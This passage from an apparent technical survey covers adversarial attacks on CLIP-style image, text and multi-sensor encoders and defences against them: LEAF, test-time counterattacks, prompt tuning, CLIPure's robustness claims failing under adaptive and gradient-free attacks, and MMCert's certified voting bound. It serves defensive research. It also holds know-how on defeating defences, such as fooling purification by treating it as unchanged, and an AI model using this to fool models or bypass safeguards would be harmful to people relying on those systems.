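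On AG-News, a dataset of news items classified by topic, accuracy under a one-character attack rose from 44.5% to 63.3%. The test was harder than the training because it used the slower, stronger attack and allowed new words. Training on random typos, without searching for harmful ones, gave about half of the improvement.

Like FARE, LEAF keeps the vectors of clean inputs close to the original ones, so an image generator such as Stable Diffusion can use the new text encoder without retraining. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report better pictures from misspelled prompts, and a 10-point improvement in search when queries had two altered characters. A model resists attacks on both pictures and texts only if both encoders are robust.

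LEAF's protection covers changes in spelling, but an attacker can still replace whole words. LEAF also gives no reason to expect protection against a hub text made of nonsense fragments, because such a text isn't a misspelled version of any caption.

### Defences that leave the model unchanged

Robust training requires access to the encoder's parameters and reduces accuracy on every input. A run-time defence processes each image when it arrives, for example by compressing it as a JPEG or comparing it with altered copies. Three newer kinds of run-time defence act at different points.

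*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) uses PGD for defence. Before classifying a picture, the system adds a small perturbation of its own, meant to move the picture's vector away from where the attacker put it. This method, test-time counterattack (TTC), needs no training and no second model. An operator can also combine it with a robustly trained encoder.

R-TPT adjusts the text prompt and leaves the picture and both encoders unchanged. For each picture, it changes a few artificial words in the category descriptions, similar to the learned prefix in Defense-Prefix, until the model assigns clear labels to altered copies of the picture.

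**Purifying the vector.** The system encodes the picture as usual, then moves its vector towards a region where the vectors of ordinary pictures lie.

*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) compares several run-time defences on the same CLIP model. These are the accuracies of the first two kinds, in per cent.

| Defence | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
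| None | 68.1 | 0.6 | 93.4 | 1.1 |
| Counterattack (TTC) | 54.7 | 35.8 | 94.1 | 18.4 |
| Prompt tuning (R-TPT) | 71.2 | 60.0 | 90.2 | 82.1 |

R-TPT seems to offer more robustness than adversarial training without lowering clean accuracy on ImageNet, but such a comparison is fair only if the attacker in both cases took the whole defence into account. A standard white-box attack on a robustly trained encoder already does this, because the encoder is an ordinary network. With a run-time defence, a standard attack may target the encoder alone and ignore the extra step. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* itself acknowledges that adaptive attacks have defeated earlier run-time defences.

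### How CLIPure's robustness disappeared

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPure*, proposed two ways of purifying a vector. CLIPure-Cos moves it in ten steps towards the text vector of "a photo of a". CLIPure-Diff uses a network from the image generator DALL·E 2 to estimate how typical a vector is, and moves it towards more typical ones. The paper's summary claims that CLIPure-Cos achieves robust accuracy of 91.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255, far above any earlier method.

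The team has since stopped relying on these figures. An attacker who knows the defence has to compute how each pixel affects the vector after purification. Purification itself follows a gradient, so this calculation needs the gradient of a gradient, but the team's code had that option switched off. The attack therefore ran without the gradient it needed, and its failure made the defence look robust.

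To check, the team used the Square attack, which needs no gradients. Under this attack, CLIPure-Cos scored 3.32% on CIFAR-10, about the same as CLIP with no defence.

The explanation is geometric. Each purification step is at right angles to the current vector, and the team had made the steps 30 times as long as the vector's own scale would suggest. One step swung the vector far past the target, and the next swung it back. Because ten is an even number, the vector pointed roughly where it had started after ten steps. The method was therefore returning almost the same vector, which also explains why it hardly changed clean accuracy.

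CLIPure-Diff held up better at first, averaging 59.9% accuracy over 13 datasets under the Square attack. Accuracy fell to 0.1% when the team tried an attack that runs the purification normally but computes gradients as if it had changed nothing. The smooth substitute for JPEG's rounding, described earlier, works on the same principle. CLIPure-Diff may still hinder an attacker who can only submit queries, but it offers no protection against one who has the model's parameters.

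The paper's summary and main tables still contain the old results, and its closing section still describes CLIPure-Diff as extremely robust. The correction also claims a large lead over FARE and TeCoA, but in that comparison both have almost exactly the clean accuracy of ordinary CLIP. This contradicts the results of Schlarmann and colleagues, so the team may have tested the wrong models.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues identify two warning signs that they missed. On a set of car pictures, CLIPure-Diff had seemed more robust with a perturbation budget of 4/255 than with one of 2/255, which should be impossible because the larger budget includes every perturbation in the smaller one. They had put this down to randomness. They also hadn't run a query attack, which doesn't use gradients. If such an attack does better than one that uses gradients, the gradients are misleading. Anyone assessing TTC,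 R-TPT or a similar defence can apply the same two checks.

### Encoders for sound, depth and heat

Some perception systems combine a camera with a microphone, a depth sensor or a thermal camera. With an encoder such as ImageBind, each additional sensor gives an attacker another input to manipulate.

*Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) aims to protect such models by keeping the encoders fixed and training a small additional layer for each kind of input on perturbed examples. The layer takes little compute to train and leaves the shared space in place, so zero-shot classification and search can still use that space. The protection has been measured but not proven. The layer receives only the vector, so if an attacker gives a photograph of a truck exactly the same vector as a photograph of a dog, no later layer can tell them apart. An adversarial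 illusion usually ends up in a region that ordinary pictures don't occupy, and a layer could learn to correct this, but an attacker who knows about the layer can include it in the optimisation.

A system can also check whether its sensors agree. If the colour camera's vector matches "a person" and the thermal camera's matches "an empty street", the system can raise an alarm or slow a vehicle down. This helps when an attacker can influence only one sensor. A printed sign, for instance, may hardly show up in a thermal image.

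The check fails if the attacker can perturb both inputs, because both can be moved towards the same point in the shared space. On ImageBind, white-box attacks at 16/255 brought images to within about 17 degrees of a chosen text. Two inputs that close to the same text would be within about 34 degrees of each other, a cosine similarity of at least 0.83. That is probably higher than the similarity of most genuine pairs from different sensors.

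*MMCert* (2024) does offer a proof, which it describes as the first for models with several kinds of input. The defence takes many random samples of the input, each containing, for example, only a small part of the colour image and a small part of the depth image. The model makes a prediction from each sample, and the defence outputs the most common one. The proof covers attacks that change a limited number of elements, such as pixels, in each kind of input by any amount.

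A simplified version of the argument shows why this works. Suppose that each input m has $n_m$ pixels, that a sample keeps $k_m$ of them, and that the attacker has changed $r_m$. The probability that a sample contains at least one changed pixel is

$$\Delta = 1-\prod_m \binom{n_m-r_m}{k_m}\Big/\binom{n_m}{k_m}$$

All other samples give the same prediction as before. The attacker can therefore take at most a share Δ of the votes from the winner and add at most Δ to a rival, so the result can't change if the winner leads by more than 2Δ.

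If two images have 224 by 224 pixels each, and each sample keeps 500 pixels from each image, an attacker who changes ten pixels in each image affects about 18% of the samples. The prediction is then safe if it leads by more than 36 percentage points. An attacker who changes 100 pixels in each affects 87% of the samples, and this argument then gives no guarantee. Keeping fewer pixels per sample would extend the guarantee to more changed pixels, but the model would have less information for its prediction.

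This kind of guarantee suits attacks that change a few pixels a lot, but it doesn't cover the perturbations in most of the experiments above, which change nearly every pixel slightly. *MMCert* was tested on finding the road in driving scenes and on recognising emotions, where it clearly outperformed an earlier certified method designed for a single input. Both tasks have a fixed set of answers to vote on. A joint embedding produces a vector that other people will use for search, captions or labels not yet written, so it has no such set and the proof doesn't carry over.
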